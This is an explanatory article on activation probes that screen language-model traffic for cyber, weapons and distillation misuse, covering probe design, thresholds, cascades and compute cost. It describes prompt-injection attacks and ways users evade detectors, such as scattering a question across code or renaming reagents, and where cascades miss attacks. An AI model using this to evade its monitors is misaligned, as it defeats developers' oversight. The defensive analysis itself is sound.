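# Detecting misuse from a language model's internal activations: coverage, cost and false alarms

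## What an activation monitor is and what it has to detect

An activation monitor is a small classifier that screens for misuse of a large language model, using the numbers the model computes while it handles a request. Misuse includes getting help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but determined users keep finding prompts that get round the training, so some developers add a separate check. Often this is an external classifier, a second language model that reads the conversation and judges whether it is harmful. An activation monitor needs little extra computation because it reuses calculations the first model has already made instead of rereading the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) says that its findings informed the monitors Google now runs on its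 Gemini models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying such monitors on its Claude models to flag cyber misuse in real time.

### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first swaps each token for a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector at every position: information drawn from that position and earlier ones in the text (the attention step) and the result of a further calculation on that position alone (the feed-forward step). In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) the rule is, in essence,

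vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + attention contribution + feed-forward contribution

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to choose the next token. One run of this computation is called a forward pass, and the intermediate vectors it produces are the model's activations.

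*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model called Gaperon, which has 32 layers and produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer. A 1,000-token prompt therefore yields about 131 million numbers. Attention reaches only backwards, so the vector at each token can reflect that token and earlier ones, and only the vector at the last token can reflect the whole input. The model normally uses these numbers just to produce the next token, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes them as "used, then discarded".

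### How a probe reaches a decision

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from activations. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation vector, w is the list of weights and b is the constant; the dot means "multiply matching entries and add the results". Suppose a model had only three numbers per token and training had produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1.5. A request gives x = (1.2, 0.3, 0.8). The weighted sum is 2.4 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.5, adding b gives 1.0, and the sigmoid of 1.0 is about 0.73. Another request gives x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4). Its total is 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.2 − 1.5 = −1.8, and its score is about 0.14. The monitor flags a request when its score is above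 a threshold that the developer picks. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags the first request and passes the second; with a threshold of 0.8, it passes both.

Researchers set the weights by running the language model over labelled examples, recording the activations, and using an optimisation procedure to adjust w and b until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. They don't need to know what any single entry in the vector stands for, and the language model itself doesn't change. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 machine-written prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons and half harmless. A score of 0.73 need not mean a 73% chance of harm. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found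 that their scores were poorly calibrated, so they treated the cases nearest the median score, rather than those nearest 0.5, as the probe's most uncertain.

### History: from diagnostic tool to monitor

Probes started out as instruments for studying neural networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted one to each of many layers in image-recognition networks to see how easily a simple classifier could identify a picture's contents from that layer alone. They compared the probes to thermometers and insisted that measuring must not influence the network. In ResNet-50, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of the validation images, while a probe on the last block of layers misclassified 31%.

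A later layer cannot hold more information about the picture than the pixels did, but Alain and Bengio argued that depth changes the form of the information. The raw bytes of a lion photograph contain the lion, for example, but nobody could quickly recognise it by reading them. Later layers put the relevant information into a form that a weighted sum can detect, and a misuse monitor relies on something similar happening with text.

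Researchers later applied probes to security. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, used them to detect instructions hidden in documents, and in 2025 Cunningham and colleagues tested them on bioweapons prompts as a lower-compute substitute for external classifiers. Security monitors have to deal with people who want to avoid detection, a difficulty the 2016 work never faced.

### Which layers, which tokens, which text

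A designer first has to decide which layers to read. McKenzie and colleagues used one layer, the 31st of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, after checking accuracy on held-back portions of their training data. In a later check, accuracy rose until about layer 30, then slowly declined. Kramár and colleagues also read a single layer from the middle of the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the vectors from every layer into one long vector. In a model of Gaperon's size, such a probe would have 131,072 weights, compared with 4,096 for a one-layer probe. On recorded attempts to extract weapons information, their all-layer probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes on fewer layers did worse.

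A probe can score every token in a prompt, so the designer also needs a rule for combining the scores. The mean uses every score but dilutes a short harmful passage in a long document. The maximum finds the passage but also triggers on a single stray high score. A moving average is a compromise between the two. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues tested in 2025, each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous value, starting from zero, and the prompt's score is the highest value reached. The invented scores below show how the three rules differ.

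| Token scores | Mean | Maximum | Moving average (highest value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tokens: one at 0.9 in second place, the rest at 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Six tokens: three at 0.1, then three at 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A hundred tokens: three in a row at 0.9 mid-text, the rest at 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the moving average flags both inputs with sustained passages but not the one with the stray token. The maximum flags all three inputs, and the mean flags none.

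A probe with attention weighting has two sets of weights, one that scores each token and another that sets how much each token counts towards the total. McKenzie and colleagues used such a probe to detect "high-stakes" conversations, meaning any in which the model's output could have serious consequences, which is a wider class than misuse. The probe flagged a request about laundering money because "money" and "launder" scored high and counted heavily. It missed another request in which "jammer" scored high, because most of the weight fell on "research" and "purposes". Kramár and colleagues objected that attention weighting raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Their alternative, MultiMax, runs several sets of scoring weights, takes the highest token score from each and adds these scores together.

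No aggregation rule performs best in every test. The mean was among the best rules in McKenzie and colleagues' tests, but in the 2025 bioweapons tests a mean probe did worse than the smallest external classifier. This is probably because the probes had to detect different things. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, whereas a dangerous question can occupy two lines of a long prompt.

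The last choice is which text to judge. Cunningham and colleagues confined their 2025 probes to prompts, partly because prompts make up the vast majority of the tokens a deployed model processes, and Kramár and colleagues also judged only inputs. But an attacker can hide a prompt's purpose by scattering a question across the functions of a computer program and asking the model to reassemble it. An attacker may also have the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the response looks innocent without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched in 2026 to judging the prompt together with the response as the model generates it. Their direct evidence for the change comes from external classifiers, not probes. Attackers found serious vulnerabilities at less than half the previous rate, although this comparison rests on thirteen vulnerabilities before the change and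 two after it.

Training a probe to judge a response while it is being written is harder because the labels cover whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange usually has a harmless opening. If training penalised every low score in a harmful exchange equally, the probe would learn to give middling scores to harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's pre-sigmoid scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted each position's loss in proportion to the exponential of its averaged score. Low-scoring openings then have almost no effect on training. A confident false alarm on a harmless exchange is penalised heavily, which is appropriate when a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

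### Two ways to be wrong

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses. Moving a given probe's threshold to lower one rate can raise the other. In another invented example, ten harmless requests score 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.85, and ten harmful ones score 0.25, 0.48, 0.58, 0.70, 0.78, 0.88, 0.91, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99.

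| Threshold | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 60% |

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds in one figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For these twenty requests it is 0.90, yet any threshold high enough to raise no false alarms misses at least five of the ten harmful requests. Something similar happens with real probes. McKenzie and colleagues report an average AUROC above 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 1% their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language model they compared it with. Low false-positive rates are the ones that matter in deployment, because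 almost all traffic is harmless, so AUROC alone is a poor guide to whether a monitor is usable.

Developers set the threshold in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues compared their 2026 classifiers at the point where each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This fixes the block rate, which approximates the false-positive rate only if nearly all those conversations are harmless. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted mix of the false-positive and false-negative rates, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary, non-cyber requests. In a cascade, where a probe only passes suspicious cases to a second detector, the probe's threshold can be much lower because a false alarm leads to some extra computation rather than a refused request.

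### Four kinds of misuse

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), the detector has to separate harmful requests from legitimate science. Anthropic gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. These requests share vocabulary, so a probe that had learned only to recognise chemistry would flag both. Developers therefore need test sets with many hard negatives, which are harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones.

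Cyberattack requests resemble legitimate ones even more closely. A defender checking whether a flaw is real may need the same working exploit as an intruder, and Anthropic says that all security capabilities are dual use. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic's rules for the Claude Fable 5 model sort requests into prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign, with a different response for each. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber safeguards on the related Claude Mythos Preview, lists developing a computer worm as prohibited, writing exploits as high-risk dual use, and finding vulnerabilities as ordinary dual use. Kramár and colleagues add that attack requests also somewhat resemble everyday coding requests, which are far more common. Whether a request is an attack depends partly on who is asking and whose system is the target, and the prompt may not include either.

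In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone plants instructions in a web page or an email, and the model carries them out when asked only to summarise the text. The detector must therefore distinguish instructions from data. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that an instruction's source is what matters, so even a harmless command in a retrieved document is a security failure if the model obeys it. Their probe classifies the difference between the model's last-token activations after it processes the user's task alone and after it also processes the document. A question phrased as a direct instruction set off the probe more than the same question occurring naturally in the text. This is the right behaviour for detecting prompt injection, and a filter for dangerous topics would not provide it.

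Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and developers routinely do it with their own models. In a distillation attack, a competitor collects the outputs in bulk without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its sample prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, is one that any customer might write. It becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A probe that scores one exchange at a time can't detect this repetition, so its scores would have to feed a system that compares accounts. The exception is when the prompts themselves are unusual, like the ones Anthropic describes that asked Claude to write out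 the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed.

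## Which misuse categories developers say they monitor this way

Anthropic says it reads activations to detect two kinds of misuse, cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. Google's Gemini monitors draw on Kramár and colleagues' work on cyberattack requests. For other categories, including distillation and some biology research, Anthropic calls its detectors "classifiers". That word could mean a probe, an external classifier or a cascade of both, so it doesn't show that Anthropic reads activations for these categories.

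In the table, "not established" marks anything the developers' descriptions do not specify. Sonnet, Opus and Fable are versions of Anthropic's Claude. Fable is the most capable of the three, and Anthropic releases it to the public with extra safeguards.

| Developer and category | Detector reads | Input or output | A flag leads to | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: CBRN weapons | Activations, then activations and text | Both | Escalation, then refusal | Sonnet 4.5, described in 2026 |
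| Anthropic: chemical and biological weapons | Not established | Not established | Block | Opus 5, July 2026 |
| Anthropic: cyberattacks | Activations | Read while the model responds | Alert to the safeguards team | Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| Anthropic: cyberattacks | Activations, then text | Both | Escalation, then fallback or block | Opus 5, July 2026; Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
| Anthropic: cyberattacks | Not established | Both | Fallback to Opus 4.8 | Opus 5.5, September 2026 |
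| Anthropic: dual-use biology | Not established | Both | Fallback to Opus 5 | Opus 5.5, September 2026 |
| Anthropic: frontier model development | Not established | Both | Fallback to Opus 5 | Opus 5.5, September 2026 |
| Anthropic: distillation | Not established | Both | Block, with no fallback | Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, September 2026 |
| Google: cyberattacks | Activations | Input, in the published tests | Not established | Gemini, 2026 |
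| OpenAI: sensitive topics | Text, in an earlier design | Not established | Escalation to a stronger monitor | Earlier models; current ones not established |

### Cyberattacks

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which its researchers had used to find more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. The same day, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced that Anthropic had built new probes specifically for cyber misuse, which measure activations as the model generates a response. The probes were meant to help the company's safeguards team find misuse and respond to it. Anthropic said only that it "may institute" real-time blocking of traffic, which would hinder some legitimate security research. It seems not to have done so on this model, since the system card for Claude Fable 5, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), describes Opus 4.6 as having no blocking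 cyber safeguards. A system card is the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and safeguards.

By July, a probe had become the first stage of a system that can block conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags to a trained language-model classifier. The results from the probe and the classifier together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

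When a user asks Opus 5 to search a compiled program for exploitable flaws, a task that Anthropic blocks, a high score from the probe sends the conversation to the second model. If the combined result is a block, the Claude apps by default rerun the request on the less capable Opus 4.8 and label the answer with that model's name. If the probe's score is low, the second model never runs, so it can't catch attacks that the probe misses.

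Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a slightly different description, in which the probe escalates whatever it flags as "cyber related". If that wording is exact, the first stage sorts traffic by topic and the second separates attack from defence, so a probe could do the first stage very well without being able to recognise misuse.

"Cyber misuse" is also narrower here than in ordinary speech. Anthropic wants the Fable 5 classifiers to block ransomware, other malware, data theft and techniques for evading detection. It also wants them to block penetration testing and exploit development, which security professionals do every day, until it has better ways of giving access only to people it trusts. The category includes phishing that delivers malware, but not fraud or social engineering without malware, game cheating, CAPTCHA solving or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets,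 although separate classifiers block some of these.

The classifiers deliberately stop some harmless work by letting a request through only if it looks very clearly safe. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Anthropic has since changed its rule on finding vulnerabilities. For Fable 5, it aimed to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. With Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, it allowed searches of source code but still blocked searches of compiled programs, which attackers without the source code are more likely to need. The newer rule probably suits a detector better, because the conversation usually shows whether a program is compiled but not how hard a flaw would be for other models to find.

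Anthropic also uses linear probes to gather material for its evaluations. To measure how Opus 5 treats vulnerability research, Anthropic sampled traffic from its monitoring probes and had a language model grade the sample. This is a sensible way to find rare conversations, but the sample would leave out any vulnerability research the probes overlooked, so the results are a poor guide to what the probes miss.

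### What a flagged user experiences

On most interfaces, a flagged request to Fable 5.1 goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the classifiers fired consistently across its tests of cyber ability, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on those tasks. An attacker who triggers the fallback still gets help, but only as much as Opus 4.8 would have given. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, which may block the request.

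After a check switches a conversation to a less capable model, the conversation stays on that model until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help article on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Switching back can set off the same check again, because the original request is still part of the conversation. If users turn automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to another model.

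When a request is blocked, companies that build on Claude through its API receive a response whose stop reason marks it as a refusal, unless they have configured a fallback. Security professionals with a legitimate need can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to have some blocks removed.

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Anthropic gave its clearest account of weapons monitoring when it announced its second generation of constitutional classifiers. A linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to an ensemble of a probe and an external classifier, which makes the final decision. The ensemble includes a probe because, in testing, it and the external classifier detected different things. Anthropic calls this its production-grade system and reports on a month of deployment on Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

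It is less clear whether later models have the same design. For Opus 5, Anthropic lists "real-time classifier guards" among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, which could mean either an external classifier or a probe. Activations probably still play a part, because Anthropic considered the earlier system cheaper and more robust than its predecessor and would have had little reason to abandon it. The table doesn't count this as coverage because it is an inference.

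The categories also differ slightly. Anthropic presented the constitutional classifiers as a defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the weapons thresholds in its 2026 system cards cover only chemical and biological ones. A statement about the safeguards attached to those thresholds is therefore not evidence about radiological or nuclear requests.

### Safeguards that Anthropic calls classifiers

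Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with the existing weapons classifiers and new ones for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and frontier AI development. The cyber safeguards include a probe, since Anthropic mentions "model-specific probes" when it describes how it tested them. It is unclear whether the classifiers for the other three categories monitor activations.

The new biology classifiers restrict advanced research as well as recognisable weapons requests. Anthropic introduced them because it judged that the underlying model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel bioweapons. Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers. According to the Anthropic help article, Opus 5.5 redirects dual-use requests in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, but still answers everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. Opus 5 has no such fallback,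 because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that worry the company.

Frontier model development is unusual on this list because a request need not harm anyone directly. Anthropic says it doesn't want to help other developers build powerful systems sooner when they may lack comparable safeguards. On Fable 5, the classifiers target work such as building pretraining pipelines, setting up training across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. In June, Anthropic changed this safeguard so that it triggers a fallback to an Opus model, as the others do. Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers and falls back to Opus 5, which has none.

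Distillation gets the strictest response. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block a flagged request without falling back to another model. The Anthropic article describes the target as attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, for example by asking it to repeat that reasoning word for word. Users can still ask Claude why it did something. The article doesn't present these classifiers as a defence against the mass collection of ordinary answers. Anthropic gives no reason for withholding the fallback here, but a slightly weaker model's reasoning would presumably be useful to a competitor too.

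Anthropic doesn't disclose in the article whether these classifiers use activations. It says the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, and can block an answer partway through. An activation monitor would cover all of this input automatically, because every token the model reads passes through the model's layers. An external classifier could cover it too if Anthropic sent it the same text. It is also unclear whether the cyber classifiers on Opus 5.5 use activations. Anthropic describes them together with those on Opus 5, so they probably share the two-stage design, but it hasn't confirmed this in the article.

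Outside testers can't easily tell whether a safeguard relies on activations or text, because a block looks the same either way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to break Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and several security firms attacked those safeguards or close copies of them. Tests like these show which requests get through.

### Prompt injection and other harms

None of the classifier types in Anthropic's help article is for prompt injection. The checks also cover web pages and files, but only for the listed topics. A retrieved page about writing exploits might trigger a fallback, but a hidden instruction to forward the user's email would not fit any of the categories. Falling back to a second model would also be a weak remedy for prompt injection, since that model would read the same hidden instruction.

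Anthropic tests its models against injected instructions and reports that Opus 5 resists them better than Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browsing. Either training alone or a detector could produce this improvement, so the result by itself is not evidence that Anthropic uses activations to detect injected instructions.

There are signs that Anthropic's probes cover more categories than it names. Carlini and colleagues described probes in general as a way to "detect specific harms at scale" and presented the cyber probes as an addition. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says its tests of harmful requests, which span 16 policy areas, left out production safeguards "such as real-time probes". The passage doesn't link those probes to particular areas, so it doesn't show that a probe monitors, say, violent extremism or drug synthesis.

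### Google and OpenAI

Kramár and colleagues' statement about Gemini is good evidence that Google reads activations in live use. It supports this for only one misuse category, cyberattacks, because those were the requests they studied. Their experiments judged only inputs, but the deployed system may differ. The experiments also don't show what Google does after a request is flagged. It could log, escalate or refuse the request, and its response could vary by product.

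OpenAI has described a cascade for earlier models in which a topic classifier picks out conversations in a sensitive field and a stronger monitor then examines them. The structure resembles Anthropic's, except that OpenAI's first detector works on text. This description doesn't establish whether OpenAI uses probes on its current models.

### Only the operator can read the activations

A monitor can read activations only on the machines where the model runs. Customers of a service such as Claude receive text, so they can't attach their own probe, but they can pass the text to any external classifier.

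This limit matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. The developer never sees the activations of a downloaded copy. Whoever runs the copy can build a monitor, as McKenzie and colleagues did with Llama-3.3-70B, but a person who wants help with an attack has no reason to. If the developer published a ready-made probe with the weights, the operator could leave it switched off. External classifiers have the same weakness, since a developer can't read conversations on somebody else's computer. The only safeguards certain to be in a downloaded copy are those trained into the weights, chiefly refusing harmful requests, and operators can weaken these refusals with further training.

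A closed model would be in the same position if someone stole its weights. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, and Anthropic wrote that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. A monitor on Anthropic's servers would not cover a stolen copy run elsewhere, so Anthropic has to keep the weights secure.

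Even the developer can't simply move a probe from one model to another, because a probe's weights fit the activations of the model it was trained on, and another model may represent the same request with different numbers. Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest to break safeguards like Fable 5's, with Opus 4.8 as the target. Anthropic could reuse the external classifier, but it had to train a new probe for Opus 4.8 on the same data. It therefore described the two systems as similar but not identical, and listed the difference among the reasons for caution about the contest's results.

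## What the monitor costs to run

Developers accept having to train a new probe for every model because each probe takes so little compute to run. On a large model, it adds roughly 0.001% to the computation for each token. Most of the remaining expense comes from handling the cases the probe flags.

### Counting the operations

The usual unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, a single multiplication or addition. A linear probe needs one of each for every number it reads. If the model has L layers and each vector holds d numbers (the model's width), a probe that reads every layer needs about

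2 × L × d operations per token

An external classifier has to run a forward pass of its own. Nearly all of its N parameters, the numbers it learned in training, take part in one multiplication and one addition for each token, so it needs about

2 × N operations per token

The second figure is far larger because a language model's layers transform each vector with tables of weights, while a probe has only a single row. In Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, each vector has 5,376 numbers, and the feed-forward step expands it to 21,504, according to a configuration that a user posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A table that does this has about 116 million weights, while the probe adds 5,376 for the same layer.

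In 2026 Cunningham and colleagues illustrated how much less computation a probe needs by comparing a probe on this model with an external classifier, the smaller Gemma 3 4B. They assumed 46 layers and a width of 4,096 for this model, which gives 377,000 operations per token for the probe. Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Those dimensions don't match the configuration, which lists 62 layers and the greater width. McKenzie and colleagues give the same two numbers. The corrected count is about 667,000 operations, which lowers the ratio to 12,000. The older Gemma 2 27B does have 46 layers, but a copy of its configuration on Hugging Face lists a width of 4,608. The 4,096 may come from multiplying 32 attention heads by 128 numbers per head, since both configurations list those values. The error hardly matters for the argument, because the probe still needs thousands of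 times less computation than the model. The newer Gemma 4 31B has 60 layers, a width of 5,376 and 30.7 billion parameters, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. An all-layer probe on it would need about 645,000 operations per token, against 61 billion for the model itself.

The 2N count also leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, McKenzie and colleagues estimate that processing each token takes 16 billion operations, plus about 262,000 for every token in the text. The extra operations add less than 7% at 4,000 tokens but double the total at about 61,000. A linear probe uses the same number of operations per token at any length, so its compute advantage grows on long conversations.

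Probes add little computation when the model is already processing the text. But if a developer wants to run a new probe over last month's conversations and hasn't saved the activations, the guarded model has to process those conversations again. For Gemma 3 27B, that takes about 54 billion operations per token, nearly seven times as many as running the 4B classifier.

### Why the second stage dominates

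The cost of a cascade depends on its escalation rate:

average cost = probe cost + escalation rate × second-stage cost

On live Sonnet 4.5 traffic, Anthropic's probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, an external classifier. Combining that rate with the corrected Gemma figures gives 0.67 million operations per token for the probe and 440 million for the classifier, which therefore accounts for more than 99.8% of total operations.

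Lowering the escalation rate therefore saves much more money than shrinking the probe. Doubling the size of the probe would raise the total cost by about 0.15%, whereas cutting escalation from 5.5% to 4.5% would lower it by 18%. A more complex probe is well worth its added cost if it sends fewer harmless conversations to the second stage. The formula assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length and that the second model reads each one once. If they were twice as long, the second stage would cost about twice as much.

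When the first stage is itself a language model, it can account for most of the cost. Before adding probes, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade whose first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore cost about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second classifier on all traffic, and the first stage made up 77% of that. Replacing the first stage with a probe removed most of the cost.

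### Where "40x" and "1%" come from

Anthropic's researchers report the costs of four systems relative to their version of the first-generation constitutional classifiers, which used separate models for prompts and responses. Anthropic says the original system added 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model. The last column below uses that figure to estimate each system's cost as a percentage of the guarded model's.

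| System | Relative overhead | Approximate share of the guarded model's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 23.7% |
| One external classifier judging whole exchanges | 150 | 35.6% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 | 6.6% |
| Probe, then a probe and external classifier together | 3.5 | 0.8% |

The published reductions are ratios between rows. Dividing 150 by 27.8 gives "5.4x", dividing 27.8 by 3.5 gives "8x", and dividing 150 by 3.5 gives 43, which the researchers round to "40x". The "~1%" in Anthropic's announcement is the 0.8% in the last row, rounded.

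The probe accounts for only part of the 40-fold saving, because the researchers also moved to a newer external classifier and made their software more efficient. If the two-model cascade cost 27.8, and that was 0.43 times the cost of running its second classifier on all traffic, then running that classifier on everything would cost about 64. Sending it only 5.5% of the traffic lowers the cost to 3.5, the published figure. By this estimate, the newer classifier and software reduced the cost from 150 to 64, and screening with a probe produced the remaining 18-fold saving. The researchers attribute a threefold saving to the updated classifier, which would leave about 14-fold for the probe. The two estimates differ because the published inputs are rounded.

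Cunningham and colleagues also report that, in an offline experiment, their monitor achieved a 100-fold saving over running their small external classifier on all traffic. Nearly all of the cost lies in the second stage, so a 100-fold saving means escalating about 1% of exchanges to it. The live system escalated more than five times that share, so its saving by the same measure was about 18-fold.

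Anthropic's 1% figure is for the classifiers "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic", but the month of live measurements was on Sonnet 4.5. The same external classifier adds a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model, so if Sonnet 4.5 is cheaper to run than Opus 4.0, as its place in Anthropic's range suggests, the overhead there would be above 1%.

### Keeping score while the model writes

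A monitor that scores responses has to update its score after every token, and the data it stores between updates adds to the memory each conversation uses. A moving average requires storing only its previous value. When a new token arrives, the server combines the token's score with that value and discards the activations. The 16-token averages that Cunningham and colleagues used in training would require storing recent scores for every conversation, so they switched to the moving average for deployment.

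Attention weighting looks harder to update. Each token's share of the result depends on the weights of all the others, so a new token changes every share. Kramár and colleagues showed that the server still doesn't need to go back over the earlier tokens. It can keep the weighted average so far and the total weight so far, and then apply

new average = old average + (new token's weight ÷ new total weight) × (new token's score − old average)

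Suppose the first two tokens have weights of 1 and 1 and scores of −1 and 1. Their average is 0 and their total weight is 2. A third token has a weight of 2 and a score of 3. It brings the total weight to 4 and makes up half of it, so the average moves halfway from 0 to 3, to 1.5. Recomputing the average from all three tokens gives the same result, (−1 + 1 + 6) ÷ 4 = 1.5.

In practice the server stores the logarithm of the total weight, because the weights are exponentials and can grow too large for the computer to represent. A probe with ten sets of attention weights needs twenty stored numbers, however long the conversation is. The method works because the probe scores each token with fixed weights. It would not work for a probe with several stacked attention layers.

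An external classifier that checks a response as it is generated needs far more memory than a probe. It has to store intermediate results for each earlier token in each of its own layers to avoid rereading the whole conversation at every check. Operation counts don't include this memory, so they probably understate the advantage of probes in live use.

### Two early experiments on cost and accuracy

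In 2025 two groups asked how much accuracy a developer gives up for these savings. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to reduce the expense of using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised running costs by about 25%. They compared two ways of reusing the guarded model's computation. One was a linear probe, and the other was a copy of the model's last layer, or last few layers, retrained to detect harmful prompts. The copy shares the original's earlier layers, so only the retrained part adds computation, and the original keeps answering users as before.

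The comparison models were external classifiers of four sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, which cost roughly 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run as the guarded model. The test set had about 6,500 harmful bioweapons prompts, 2,500 of them from people attacking an earlier system, and harmless prompts chosen partly because they looked dangerous. The researchers scored each detector on how many harmful prompts it caught at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

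| Detector | Assumed cost, as a share of the guarded model | Accuracy was close to |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the mean of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | The 25% classifier |

Anthropic did not disclose the model's dimensions, so the compute figures for the retrained layer and the first two probes are only illustrative. The 0.1% figure is about a hundred times the estimate from counting operations for a model like Gemma. The probe with an added question takes more compute because the model must process the extra text. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one.

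The researchers then put each detector in front of a classifier as large as the guarded model. Both the moving-average probe and the retrained layer cut the large classifier's cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. Below about 5% of the large classifier's cost, the probe did best because it left more of the budget for escalating prompts to the large classifier. By the cascade formula, the retrained layer uses 4.25 points of a 5% budget, leaving enough to escalate 0.75% of prompts, whereas the probe leaves enough for 4.9%.

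This experiment can establish only so much, because the recorded attacks came from people trying to beat other detectors, and none of them had looked for a weakness in the probes. The small classifiers might also have done better with more training data.

McKenzie and colleagues worked with open models and tried to detect a broader category, conversations with serious consequences. They trained probes on synthetic examples from GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts and records of models using software tools. They compared the probes with versions of Llama and Gemma that had 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of these models were only prompted to judge the conversations, while others were also trained for the task.

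Their attention probe ranked conversations better than the 1-billion-parameter models and about as well as models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The largest prompted models did better than the probe. The researchers suspected that they had not found good training settings for one of the 12-billion-parameter models, so its results may understate what it can do. Training the probe on as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used noticeably improved it. With more of these examples, it did better than the prompted 70-billion-parameter model, although the researchers didn't give the external classifiers the same extra training.

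They estimated that their probe used six orders of magnitude less computation than an 8-billion-parameter classifier, with 16,384 operations per token against 16 billion. The probe read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, which has a width of 8,192. Counting both of the probe's sets of weights, as in the derivation above, would double its operations but barely affect the comparison. The ratio is much higher than in the Gemma example mainly because the Gemma probe read 62 layers.

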